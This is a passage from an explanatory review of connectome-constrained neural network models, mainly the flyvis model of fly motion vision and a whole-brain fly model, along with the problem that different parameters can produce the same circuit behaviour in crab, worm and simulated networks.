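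Li, Deng and Wang reported in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) that grid-like activity appeared even in networks with no spatial task and no recurrent connections. They concluded that grids are an effective code in general. The result could equally mean that the definition of "grid-like" is loose enough to fit activity in many networks, regardless of what they compute.

### A test for built-in features

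These cases suggest a way to tell whether a network discovered a feature or received it from its designers. The evidence depends on a comparison:

(share of networks that develop the feature when trained on the task) / (share that develop it in a control)

The control should have the same architecture, constraints and readout, but not the part of the task that supposedly explains the feature. Suppose 90% of the trained networks and 80% of the controls develop the feature. The ratio of the two rates is 1.1, so the feature is almost no evidence that the task favours it. If only 5% of the controls develop it, the ratio is 18 and the evidence is much stronger. By this test, hexagonal grids are weak evidence about path integration, because models without path integration also form them. A common orientation among the grids is much better evidence.

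Researchers can also run the reverse experiment, keeping the task and removing one constraint at a time. If the network performs as well without the constraint but the feature disappears, the task does not require the feature, and the explanation depends on the constraint. Researchers then need evidence, separate from the feature itself, that the animal is subject to that constraint. They have such evidence for positive weights in the fly, because physiologists have shown that its receptor neurons excite projection neurons, but they do not have it for difference-of-Gaussians place cells.

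Selecting among networks can produce a match with biology even when each network is sound. If a feature arises by chance in 5% of networks, a researcher who tries 40 settings can expect to find it in about two. A fair count includes every network trained, uses a definition of the feature fixed beforehand, and applies the same definition to smoothed noise and untrained networks. It also includes networks in which the feature is hard to measure, so the average of about six inputs per Kenyon cell needs some caution.

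Designers are less likely to build a prediction into a network by accident if it concerns something they did not use to choose the network's settings. The extension from fly to mouse tested a prediction of this kind, with mixed results. The figures Wang and colleagues published for both tasks show that the agreement with the mouse depends on the choice of task.

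## Networks built on a measured wiring diagram: the fly's motion vision

A connectome-constrained network uses measured wiring in place of many design choices that can make a network match the brain by accident. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes flyvis, a network with the wiring of the fruit fly's motion-detecting neurons, trained to estimate motion in film clips. The paper compares the trained network's units with published recordings of the corresponding neurons.

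### How a fly's neurons detect motion

A fruit fly's eye has about 700 to 900 facets in a hexagonal lattice. The optic lobe lies behind the eye, and its layers consist of columns, one for each facet. Many types of neuron occur exactly once per column, so nearly the same small circuit repeats across the visual field.

Signals from the eye soon split into an ON pathway and an OFF pathway. ON cells become more active when the light gets brighter, and OFF cells when it gets darker. The ON pathway leads to the T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and the OFF pathway leads to the T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges. T4 and T5 cells each come in four subtypes, one for each cardinal direction of motion. They are the first direction-selective neurons on the route from the eye, since the cells that feed them respond about equally to motion in any direction.

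A single photoreceptor cannot signal direction, because an edge changes the brightness there in the same way whichever side it comes from. The circuit has to compare neighbouring points at different times. T4 cells do this with fast excitation from one place and delayed inhibition from another. Suppose neighbouring columns view points 5.8° apart and an edge moves at 58° per second, so it takes 100 milliseconds to get from one point to the next. A cell receives excitation from its own column immediately and inhibition from the column above after a 100-millisecond delay. If the edge moves up, the inhibition arrives 200 milliseconds after the excitation, too late to cancel it. If the edge moves down, it passes the upper column first, so the inhibition arrives at the same time as the excitation and cancels it. The cell therefore responds to upward motion.

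### From wiring to 734 parameters

Lacking a single map of the whole optic lobe, Lappalainen and colleagues combined reconstructions of 1,801 neurons from two electron-microscope datasets, one of which covered only seven columns of one layer. They calculated the average number of synapses between each pair of cell types at each distance across the lattice, then repeated this pattern over 721 columns. The resulting network has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, with no differences between columns. They assigned the signs of the connections mostly from data on which transmitters each cell type produces, and guessed for a minority of types.

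Many neurons in this part of the brain do not spike. They release transmitter in amounts that depend on their voltage, so the model computes a voltage *V* for each neuron *i*:

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + V₀ + eᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

sᵢⱼ = α σ N f(Vⱼ)

Here τ is the neuron's time constant and V₀ its resting potential. The term eᵢ is the light reaching a photoreceptor and is zero for all other cells. The input sᵢⱼ from neuron *j* depends on the number of synapses *N*, the sign σ and the strength α of a single synapse. The function *f* returns zero for negative voltages and leaves positive ones unchanged, because a neuron below its threshold releases no transmitter.

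The connectome fixes *N*, and the transmitter data fix σ. Training sets τ and V₀ for each cell type and α for each pair of connected types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell are therefore twice as strong as five, but five from another type, such as Tm3, could be stronger or weaker than five from Mi1.

Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many quantities they would have had to fit under weaker assumptions:

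| Assumptions, each added to those above | Quantities to fit |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| Cells of one type share their parameters, and all columns have the same wiring | 3.0 million |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 385,000 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the connectome exist | about 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

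The 734 parameters are 604 synapse strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting potentials. The model has 65 cell types because it counts one large cell, CT1, as two, since it has separate compartments in two layers. Most of the reduction in the number of parameters comes from the eye's repeating layout, and the last factor of about 500 comes from the connectome. In a brain region without repeating columns, the same method would leave far more parameters to fit.

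### Training on film clips

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each point in an image appears to move. They used 23 sequences from the computer-animated film *Sintel*, for which the true flow is available. They converted the sequences to greyscale, sampled them at 721 points and showed them to the network in excerpts of about 0.8 seconds. To obtain more examples, they also flipped and rotated the clips and varied the contrast and brightness.

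A second network, the decoder, translated the activity of the later cell types into arrows representing motion. According to *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), the decoder has 7,427 parameters, ten times as many as flyvis itself. Despite its size, it cannot compute motion on its own, because it receives the activity of only one moment at a time and so cannot compare a point's present brightness with its past brightness. The information about motion must already be in the activity of the model neurons.

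The researchers trained flyvis and the decoder together to reduce the error in the estimated flow. An additional term kept the average activity of each cell type from falling to zero or growing without limit. They trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task. The networks ended up with different parameters and slightly different errors, and the main comparisons used the ten with the lowest error.

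### What agreed with the recordings

No recordings of neural activity entered the training, so Lappalainen and colleagues could test the networks against the results of 26 earlier studies. They first flashed a bright or dark disc at each network and calculated an index for each cell type:

FRI = (r_ON − r_OFF) / (r_ON + r_OFF)

The *r* terms are the peak responses to the bright and dark discs. A cell with responses of 6 and 2 scores 0.5 and counts as ON, while a negative score means OFF. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the median score across the networks had the correct sign for all of them. The network with the lowest task error had the correct sign for 30.

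To test responses to motion, the researchers moved bright and dark edges across the model eye in 12 directions and at six speeds. To calculate an index of direction selectivity, they represented each response as an arrow in the direction of motion, added the arrows and divided the length of the sum by the total response. With four directions and responses of 8, 2, 2 and 2, the sum has a length of 6 and the total response is 14, so the index is 0.43. A cell that responds equally to all directions scores 0. The model's T4 cells were direction-selective for bright edges and its T5 cells for dark edges, as in the fly, and the nine main inputs to these cells were not direction-selective.

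The parts of the visual field these inputs respond to also matched the recordings. Tm3 and Tm4 cells responded to light up to two columns away, while the other inputs responded only up to about one column away.

The model also reproduced the mechanism in T4. Fast excitation came from the centre of the cell's field and delayed inhibition from one side, and the timing of inhibition from the Mi4 cells accounted for most of the difference between the two directions. This evidence is less independent than the tuning results, because the researchers analysed input currents in networks selected for tuning that already matched the recordings. Experimenters also disagree about the mechanism. A referee's report on the first submitted version, in the journal's *Peer Review File*, lists three positions: that T4 and T5 strengthen responses to motion in the preferred direction and suppress responses to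 the opposite direction, that they only suppress, as in the published model, and that they do neither.

That result agrees with *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*, in which Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2019) fitted a model of T4 and T5 directly to electrical recordings from those cells. Flyvis yielded a similar account from wiring and a task. Gruntman also worked on flyvis, but its training did not use his recordings.

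### What disagreed, and what nobody has tested

The model failed most clearly on the Tm4 cell, one of the main inputs to T5. A flash of light on a single facet made the model's Tm4 more active, but it makes the fly's less active. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern whose brightness rises gradually and drops sharply, a response that depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan later found that almost none of the 50 networks reproduced this turning.

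Flyvis also predicted direction selectivity in cells where nobody had measured it. Lappalainen and colleagues say five cell types might respond selectively to moving bright edges. The most interesting is TmY3, which receives no input from other cells known to be motion-selective, so it could belong to a separate motion pathway. Two referees of the first version asked for an experiment on TmY3, but the published paper still presents this as a possibility.

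These predictions do not follow directly from the local wiring. To detect direction, a cell needs unevenly arranged inputs from several columns, but only 12 of the 19 cell types with such inputs were direction-selective in the model.

### Which information the predictions need

In one control, Lappalainen and colleagues kept all the measured wiring, gave the network random parameters and trained only the decoder. The network's ON and OFF preferences were still accurate, but its direction selectivity was poor. The ON and OFF preferences therefore come mainly from the wiring and its signs, and are weak evidence that training on motion found the fly's solution. Direction selectivity in T4 and T5 is better evidence because it depended on training.

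The researchers also trained networks with parts of the connectome left out, so training had to fill them in. The networks still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately as long as they had the signs of the connections. Networks given the connections between individual cells, without synapse counts, still predicted which cells were direction-selective but not which direction each preferred. A list of which cell types connect was not enough to identify the direction-selective cells.

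The division into cell types also mattered, though more for some types than others. When the four T4 subtypes shared one set of parameters and the four T5 subtypes shared another, the predictions were as good as before, so the differences between the subtypes' preferred directions must come from the positions of their inputs. But when all 37 excitatory types shared one set and all 22 inhibitory types shared another, the predictions were about as poor as with random parameters.

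Networks with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs. The correlation across the 50 networks was 0.60, so task error accounted for about a third of the variation in realism. Task error is useful for ranking networks when no recordings exist, but it can't reliably identify the right one.

Flyvis performs its task only modestly well. In Dhawan's evaluation on 16 film excerpts, ten leading Flyvis networks had only about 6% less error than a program that always reports no motion, while a conventional convolutional network with about a million parameters had 15% less. Excellent performance therefore cannot explain the match with the fly. The choice of task also affects the match, according to the title of a 2024 conference poster, *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling*. Lappalainen and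 colleagues chose optic flow because biologists already knew that this circuit detects motion, and choosing a task for a less familiar circuit would be harder.

### Why sparse wiring may help

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method works partly because each neuron connects to few others, which leaves fewer ways to perform the task. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, training 25 networks at each of several levels of connectivity. They treated each trained network as if it were a brain, copying its connections and signs into a new network that they then trained on the same digits.

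The median correlation between the activity of matching units in the original network and its copy was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. When the copy also received noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every connection density. Flyvis lies between these cases because synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between two given cell types, but not how those strengths compare with those between other pairs of types.

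A referee of the first version questioned both comparisons. A unit in a sparse network can be identified by its connections, but units in a dense network are nearly interchangeable. A copy of the dense network could therefore use the same mechanism with its units in a different order, and comparing supposedly matching units would give a low correlation. The referee also pointed out that training with the noisy estimates explicitly rewarded the copy for staying close to the original weights, so a high correlation is unsurprising. The experiment supports the narrower claim that sparse wiring makes it easier to predict what a particular neuron does, but it is less convincing as evidence that dense networks use more varied mechanisms.

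### Training with less anatomical detail

Three years before flyvis, Mano, Creamer and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting individual neural responses with anatomically constrained task optimization*, obtained part of this match from much smaller networks. They gave the networks the basic anatomy of the fly's motion circuit and trained them to estimate movement in natural scenes. Individual units took on many properties of the corresponding neurons, including the separation into ON and OFF motion detectors, a separation that classical models of motion detection do not predict.

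The match was closest for networks trained to cope with noise. Real neurons' signals are noisy, so a solution that works only with noise-free signals would be of little use to a fly. Flyvis training also included noise, but only in the images.

The two studies give different but compatible explanations of the ON and OFF split. In flyvis, most of the split comes from the measured signs and is present before training. The smaller networks show why the split might help an animal judge motion in natural scenes. A simple network is better suited to that question, because copying the fly's wiring in detail builds the split into the network from the start.

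Researchers have trained similar networks for other circuits. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, a review, describes one with connectivity based on the mouse retina. After training on moving dots, its units resembled cell types in the retina's direction-selective circuit. *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions* models a later stage of the fly's pathway. Its networks receive motion signals like those of T4 and T5 and learn to detect an object on a collision course, as the fly neuron LPLC2 does.

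### A whole brain without training

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took nearly the opposite approach. Their model covers 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire connectome and involves no training. Every neuron follows the same equations for its voltage *v* and its synaptic input *g*:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

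The resting voltage v₀ is −52 millivolts, and the neuron spikes when its voltage reaches −45. Each spike from an upstream neuron changes *g* by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards for excitation and downwards for inhibition. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds.

For example, a spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses raises *g* by 27.5 millivolts. Because *g* fades before the voltage can rise by the same amount, the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 required for the neuron to fire. Two such spikes at the same moment would make it fire.

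Shiu and colleagues took all the cell properties from earlier work on flies but chose one value for the strength of a synapse by hand, so that strong activation of the sugar-sensing neurons drove a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They therefore fixed the strength of that one response in advance, but they used the same synapse value for every other prediction.

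The researchers identified 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region and activated each in the model and, with light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of those made flies extend the proboscis. Of the other 95 types, which it predicted would have no effect, 4 also caused extension. The model was therefore correct for 95% of the types, but always predicting no effect would have been correct for 87%, because only 14 types caused extension.

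More surprisingly, the model predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit MN9 but not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. Earlier research had linked these neurons to attraction to low concentrations of salt. In living flies, activating them likewise reduced the response to weak sugar water but did not prevent the response to a solution 20 times as concentrated. Activating bitter-sensing neurons suppressed both responses.

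Shiu and colleagues also silenced neurons in thirsty flies. The model predicted that six types of neuron were necessary for the normal response to water, and five of them were. It predicted that five other types were unnecessary, and four of them were unnecessary.

Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell, aBN1, which helps trigger grooming. In the model, only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1, which one would not expect from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from flies confirmed this result. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that JO-F also drives three inhibitory neurons that cancel its direct effect. Silencing these three neurons in the model allowed JO-F to activate aBN1, but the researchers had not yet tried this in a fly.

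Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions came from the screen of 106 types, where "no effect" was usually the right answer. Without the screen, the figure was 84%, which is a fairer measure of the model. Overall accuracy fell only to 85% and 88% when they changed the synapse strength by 30% in either direction.

The model's failures come from what it leaves out. All its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. The model therefore did not predict that a neuron type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It also did not predict the role of Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model does not include.

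The signs of connections mattered here, as they did in flyvis. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in the fly, but Shiu and colleagues assumed it always inhibits them. When they treated it as excitatory instead, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%.

Training is therefore unnecessary for some questions. The whole-brain model can show which neurons a strong signal reaches and whether the signal excites or inhibits them. Its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and the researchers warn that it may poorly simulate precise timing, which motion detection depends on. Flyvis with its full wiring but random parameters failed at direction selectivity for much the same reason, since the wiring does not show how fast each cell responds.

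### From a brain model to a simulated fly

Neither model controls a body. Flyvis outputs an estimate of motion, and the whole-brain model outputs the activity of motor neurons and of the cells that carry commands out of the brain. Shiu and colleagues had to assume that the fly is more likely to lift its proboscis when the motor neuron MN9 fires faster. An embodied model would send such signals to a simulated body, whose movements would change the model's sensory input.

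Lappalainen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that detailed mechanical models of the fly's body had made it possible to contemplate a model of the whole animal. Incomplete wiring maps were still an obstacle. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because its sensory inputs and motor neurons all lie within the FlyWire map. Many other behaviours depend on neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord, and these are incomplete in the map. Dhawan cites a connectome of the male fly's entire central nervous system, published in 2026, which removes part of this obstacle.

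Lifelike movement in an embodied model would be weak evidence that its brain works like a fly's, because a controller trained to move the body could produce a convincing walk even if the connectome contributed little. To make a stronger case, researchers would have to report which parts they trained and show that silencing a particular neuron changes the simulated behaviour in the same way as it changes a living fly's.

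## Why the same wiring or the same behaviour allows different mechanisms

The 50 flyvis networks had the same wiring and the same task, but some of them predicted different responses for the same neuron, so they cannot all be right about the fly. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether only one mechanism fits the available data or several fit equally well. It affects any model that researchers judge by its wiring, its behaviour or both.

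### A chain of two neurons

Suppose neuron 1 receives an input *u* and excites neuron 2. A connectome shows the connections, and each has a weight of 1. It does not show the gains g₁ and g₂, which determine how strongly each neuron responds to what it receives. The activity of the two neurons is

x₁ = g₁u

x₂ = g₂x₁ = g₁g₂u

An experimenter supplies an input of 1 and measures an output of 6 at neuron 2. Gains of (2, 3), (3, 2) and (1, 6) all fit, as does any other pair whose product is 6. Measuring the output for other inputs does not narrow the choice, because every such pair gives 12 for an input of 2 and 18 for an input of 3.

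A single recording from neuron 1 is enough to identify the gains. If its activity is 2, the gains are 2 and 3. An experimenter who cannot reach neuron 1 could instead stimulate neuron 2, adding 1 to its input. The output then rises to 9, 8 or 12 for the three pairs. Silencing neuron 1 would not distinguish the pairs, because the output falls to 0 whatever the gains are.

For any given input, all the pairs give the same output, so the ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to know more than the output, such as which neuron does most of the amplifying.

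### A neuron that excites itself

In the chain, a wrong gain makes a number too large or too small. When a circuit contains a loop, a wrong gain can change the kind of behaviour the circuit produces. Suppose a neuron excites itself through a connection with a weight of 1:

τ dx/dt = −x + g(x + u)

If the gain *g* is below 1, the activity settles at gu/(1 − g). When the input ends, the activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − g). With τ at 20 milliseconds and an input of 1, four gains give these results:

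| Gain | During the input | After the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 1 | fades with a time constant of 40 ms |
| 0.9 | settles at 9 | fades with a time constant of 200 ms |
| 1.0 | rises at a steady rate | stays where it is |
| 1.1 | rises faster and faster | keeps growing |

A real neuron's activity would eventually level off, but the same wiring diagram can still describe a relay that soon loses its input, a memory that holds it, or an unstable cell. Circuits that have to hold a signal, such as the fly's compass, depend on this kind of feedback, so small errors in their unmeasured quantities can have large effects.

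Whether two mechanisms can be distinguished also depends on what is measured. If the time constant τ is also unknown, a fading time of 200 milliseconds fits both a τ of 20 milliseconds with a gain of 0.9 and a τ of 100 milliseconds with a gain of 0.5. The response to a steady input separates the two cases, because it settles at 9 in the first and at 1 in the second.

### One stomach rhythm from many circuits

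The classic biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons that controls the muscles of the stomach. Its pyloric circuit produces a rhythm in which three kinds of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts one after another. The PD neurons are electrically coupled to a pacemaker neuron, and modellers often treat the whole group as a single cell, which reduces the circuit to three cells.

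Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this three-cell circuit, varying the synapse strengths and the properties of the neurons. Very different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable activity. This case is harder than the chain, where recording from every neuron removes the ambiguity. Here, the wiring diagram and a recording of the circuit's normal rhythm are not enough to work out its synapse strengths and cell properties.

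*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that many settings of a circuit must lead to the same output, because the circuit has many more adjustable quantities than its output has independent features. For example, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a recent modelling study that uses simpler model neurons, describes the timing of the pyloric rhythm with five measures, while its model circuits have 15 parameters. All the circuits selected for similar timing started and ended their bursts in the same order, but seven of the 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

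Each parameter can have a wide range even if only some combinations work. In the two-neuron chain, g₁ can have any positive value, but g₂ must then equal 6/g₁. Parameters in a larger circuit can compensate for one another in similar ways. The modelling study had too few circuits to determine how their parameters were related.

Simulations show what is possible, but not necessarily what happens in animals. In *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) therefore made several measurements of the same circuit in each crab they studied. The strength of two identified synapses varied considerably between crabs, as did the size of a current that a neuromodulator evokes. The abstract of a later invited talk, *Differential Resilience to Perturbation of Circuits with Similar Performance*, reports two- to sixfold variation in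 ion-channel genes, receptor genes and many of the circuit's conductances. It concludes that each animal probably has its own "good enough" solution, which may change over the animal's life.

If so, averaging measurements from several animals can produce a model that fits none of them. Suppose one animal has gains of 1 and 6 in the two-neuron chain and another has gains of 6 and 1. Both chains produce an output of 6. Each gain averages 3.5, so the averaged model produces an output of 12.25.

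Some unknown quantities matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 models of the pyloric circuit with different parameters and similar output. The rhythm was more robust to changes in the synapses than to changes in the currents that flow through each neuron's own channels. A connectome of this circuit would therefore leave out the quantities that need the most precise values. This may not be true of the fly's motion circuit, which responds to input and does not have to generate a rhythm.

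### How few recordings can be enough

A single recording fixed the gains in the two-neuron chain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, investigated how many recordings a large network needs. They could not check the answer in a real brain, where most of the activity is unknown, so they used an artificial network, which they called the teacher.

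The researchers gave a second network, the student, the same connections as the teacher but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as their gain and their bias, a constant that makes a neuron more or less easily active. They adjusted the student until a sample of its neurons matched the activity of the same neurons in the teacher. They then tested whether the student's other neurons, which they had not used in the fitting, also matched.

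Two of the teachers had wiring from fly connectomes, one from the circuit that controls movement in the larva and the other from the system that tracks the adult fly's heading. Across the teachers they tried, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the rest well above chance. The predictions for unrecorded neurons failed when the student did not have the teacher's connections. In Dhawan's summary, connectivity often leaves a network's dynamics undetermined, but recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can resolve the ambiguity.

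The minimum number of recordings depended on the dimension of the network's activity, not on the number of neurons. For example, if the activity of 1,000 neurons consists of two signals mixed in different proportions, recording a few suitable neurons is enough to recover both signals. A network of 10,000 neurons with the same two signals would need no more recordings. The connectome then shows which mixture reaches each unrecorded neuron. Some neurons are more informative than others, and the theory estimates which ones experimenters should record first.

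This result makes connectomes more useful, but predictions well above chance can still be far from accurate. The student also used the same kind of equations as the teacher, so with the right parameters it could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly. No model of a fly can do this, because real neurons have processes that the equations leave out.

The practical value of the result also depends on how many dimensions real brains have. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 for the worm *C. elegans* (a tenth of its neuron count), hundreds for the zebrafish (less than 0.1% of its neuron count), and between about 10,000 and 1 million for the mouse. The mouse figures are extrapolations. All the estimates grow as experimenters record more neurons, and they also depend on how varied the animal's behaviour was and how long the recording lasted.

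A low estimate of the dimension of neural activity may reflect a short recording. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) calculated how many dimensions an experimenter would find in a randomly connected network with a recording of realistic length. The result matched the low values found in animals and hardly changed when many of the network's properties did. A model can therefore match the dimension of a brain's activity without resembling its circuit. The study suggests varying the strength of an external input as a more discriminating test. As the input to its networks grows, the dimension of their activity rises over some ranges and falls over others.

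A small sample of neurons may not reveal the process a network carries out, even when that process is simple. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes a simulated network of a million neurons whose collective activity carried out one simple process. Samples of a few hundred to a few thousand neurons were too small to reconstruct that process accurately. While the sample was a tiny part of the network, the error shrank with the square root of the sample size, so cutting the error to a tenth took 100 times as many neurons. The error fell faster when the sample was a larger part of the network. This does not contradict Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, because their student networks had the connections of every unrecorded neuron, while this reconstruction used only the neurons in the sample.

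### Opposite solutions in the fly's motion circuit

Flyvis was built using a connectome and a task but no recordings of neural activity, so the theory gives reason to expect more than one solution. The doctoral thesis *From Connectome to Computation* reports that networks with the same wiring and task made different predictions for the same neurons, which is why the researchers trained many networks instead of one.

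Lappalainen and colleagues sorted the 50 networks by how each cell type responded to film clips. For many types, the networks fell into distinct groups. The T4c cell, which in the fly responds to bright edges moving upwards, had three:

| T4c cell in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

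The group with the correct direction had the lowest error, but it beat the group with the opposite direction by less than 0.4%. A network could therefore do the task about equally well with this motion detector reversed. This is probably because the decoder trained together with the rest of the network. If a T4c cell responds to downward motion, the decoder can learn to treat its activity as a sign of downward motion. In the fly, however, T4c cells connect to particular downstream neurons, so a reversed cell could make the fly turn the wrong way.

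The two solutions differ in the roles of the cells Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4c from opposite sides. In the fly, Mi4 responds to light getting brighter and Mi9 to light getting darker, so the delayed inhibition for a bright edge comes from the Mi4 side, above the centre of the T4c cell's field. In the networks with the reversed T4c, Mi4 responded to darkening and Mi9 to brightening, so a bright edge triggered inhibition from the other side. Both groups of networks had identical wiring and differed only in their trained parameters.

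A single measurement can separate these groups, as one recording did in the chain. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the networks whose T4c cells preferred upward motion, the Mi4 and Mi9 cells in those networks also had the correct preferences. A recording from one cell type can therefore correct a model's predictions for others. Physiologists already knew the preferences of all three types, so here the method confirmed known facts. It would be more useful in a circuit where they had recorded from only one cell type.

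Choosing the networks with the lowest task error may not be a reliable substitute for such a recording. Karaneen and colleagues (2026) tested this strategy in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* by training new sets of networks under nominally identical conditions. Task performance remained similar, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably have the tuning measured in the fly. Small changes in error were enough to reorder the groups.

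This weakens the case for selecting networks by task error but does not directly contradict the correlation of 0.60 that Lappalainen and colleagues found between low error and realistic tuning. Networks that do badly on the task may well be less realistic on average, even if tiny differences among the best ones mean nothing. The gap between the two direction-selective groups was tiny, so researchers who pick a mechanism because its group had the lowest error would need to show that the group still has the lowest error when they repeat the training.

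Behavioural tests leave a similar ambiguity. In an illusion called reverse-phi, a moving pattern switches between dark and bright at every step, and both people and flies respond as if it were moving the other way. Dhawan tested all 50 flyvis networks on a version that researchers had used with flies. With a pattern that repeated every 30°, 46 networks signalled the reversed direction at 98.6° per second, but only 25 did at 65.7° per second. Nearly all gave the correct direction for an ordinary moving pattern at both speeds. The networks have the same wiring and training, yet only half show the illusion at the slower speed. Dhawan could not explain the drop.

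Conventional convolutional networks, which have none of the fly's wiring, also reversed direction under some conditions. Being susceptible to the illusion is therefore weak evidence that a model detects motion as a fly does.

The networks also differed in how much they relied on the fly's known motion detectors, T4 and T5. When Dhawan silenced the output of these cells, 40 of the 50 networks could still estimate motion in at most two of eight test clips. The other ten could do so in more clips, so they must have had some other way to estimate motion.

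### The worm, where the wiring has been known for longest

In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in living nematode worms of the species *C. elegans* and recorded how other neurons responded. The responses differed from what the worm's wiring predicted, partly because its neurons also communicate by releasing substances that act beyond their synapses. *C. elegans* should be one of the easiest animals in which to predict activity from wiring, since it has only 302 neurons and anatomists have reconstructed their connections several times.

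The worm's wiring may still be informative despite this result. A prediction can fail because the map lacks a route by which signals travel, or because the modeller assumed the wrong strengths, signs or gains for the routes it contains. Only the first problem requires a new kind of map.

Other researchers work in the opposite direction and infer the connections from recorded activity, but neurons they do not record can mislead them. Suppose neuron A excites a hidden neuron with a weight of 0.5, and the hidden neuron excites neuron B with a weight of 0.8. If researchers record only A and B, A will appear to influence B with a strength of 0.4, although no synapse connects them. A hidden neuron that drives both A and B can also create an apparent connection, especially if its signal reaches A first.

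*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) proves a general version of this for its own method. The inferred influence between two neurons equals the average true influence plus a bias that depends on how the activity of unrecorded neurons relates to that of recorded ones. The study argues that this bias is much smaller in the worm because the recordings cover 189 of its 302 neurons. High coverage should help, but the bias depends on which neurons are missing as well as how many. One unrecorded neuron with strong connections to many others could distort more estimates than dozens of weakly connected ones.

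To reach that coverage, the study combines recordings from different worms, on the assumption that they share the same dynamics because their wiring is so similar. The crab stomach circuit is a reason to be cautious about this assumption, because its identified neurons and synapses are the same from one animal to the next but the strengths of those synapses differ considerably. Pooled data can show what is typical of worms without describing how any one worm works.

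### What more data can and cannot fix

Recording more neurons removes the ambiguity caused by unrecorded ones, at least in simulations. *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* used a smaller version of flyvis, with 13,741 neurons and 434,122 connections, to generate artificial recordings. From these, the method recovered the network's structure and dynamics, and correctly predicted the effects of removing connections. This was much easier than it would be with real recordings, because the simulated neurons all followed one known type of equation.

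Recording a circuit for longer does not always help. If the circuit produces its normal rhythm throughout, the data cannot distinguish two sets of parameters that give the same rhythm. Experimenters then have to disturb the circuit, as in the chain, where stimulating neuron 2 directly revealed its gain. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a similar example from rhythm-producing networks, in which brief currents shift the timing of the cycle and so reveal the strengths of connections between individual neurons.

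Such disturbances can also show which modelling assumptions are worth keeping. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* fitted networks to recordings of the cortex, then tested whether they could predict the effect of switching off a brain area with light, which the fitting data did not include. Predictions improved when the inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, as they do in the animal. Other realistic features made no significant difference or made the predictions worse, so adding biological detail does not always make a fitted model more reliable.

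Fitting a model to data cannot add a process that its equations leave out. If a neuron receives a chemical signal missing from the equations, fitting will adjust the neuron's gain or synapses to compensate. The model may then match every existing recording but fail as soon as the chemical signal changes. A connectome does not reveal this error, because the model's wiring is correct.

Finally, some of the variation reflects real differences between animals. If animals produce the same behaviour with different parameters, no single set of parameters is correct for the species, however much data researchers collect. Researchers can instead fit a model to one animal, or describe the whole family of solutions and identify what its members have in common. The 50 flyvis networks suit the second approach. Together they correctly predicted the known ON and OFF preferences, even though individual networks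 disagreed about T4c's preferred direction.

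## Testing whether the real wiring matters

If the same wiring allows several mechanisms, a model's success does not show that its wiring is responsible. Researchers often test this by comparing the model with null wirings, which are copies whose connections they have shuffled or rewired. If the measured wiring performs better, they conclude that the circuit's structure explains its function. That conclusion depends on what the null wirings still share with the real one, and on how researchers set the quantities that a connectome leaves out, such as how excitable each neuron is.

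### What a null wiring keeps

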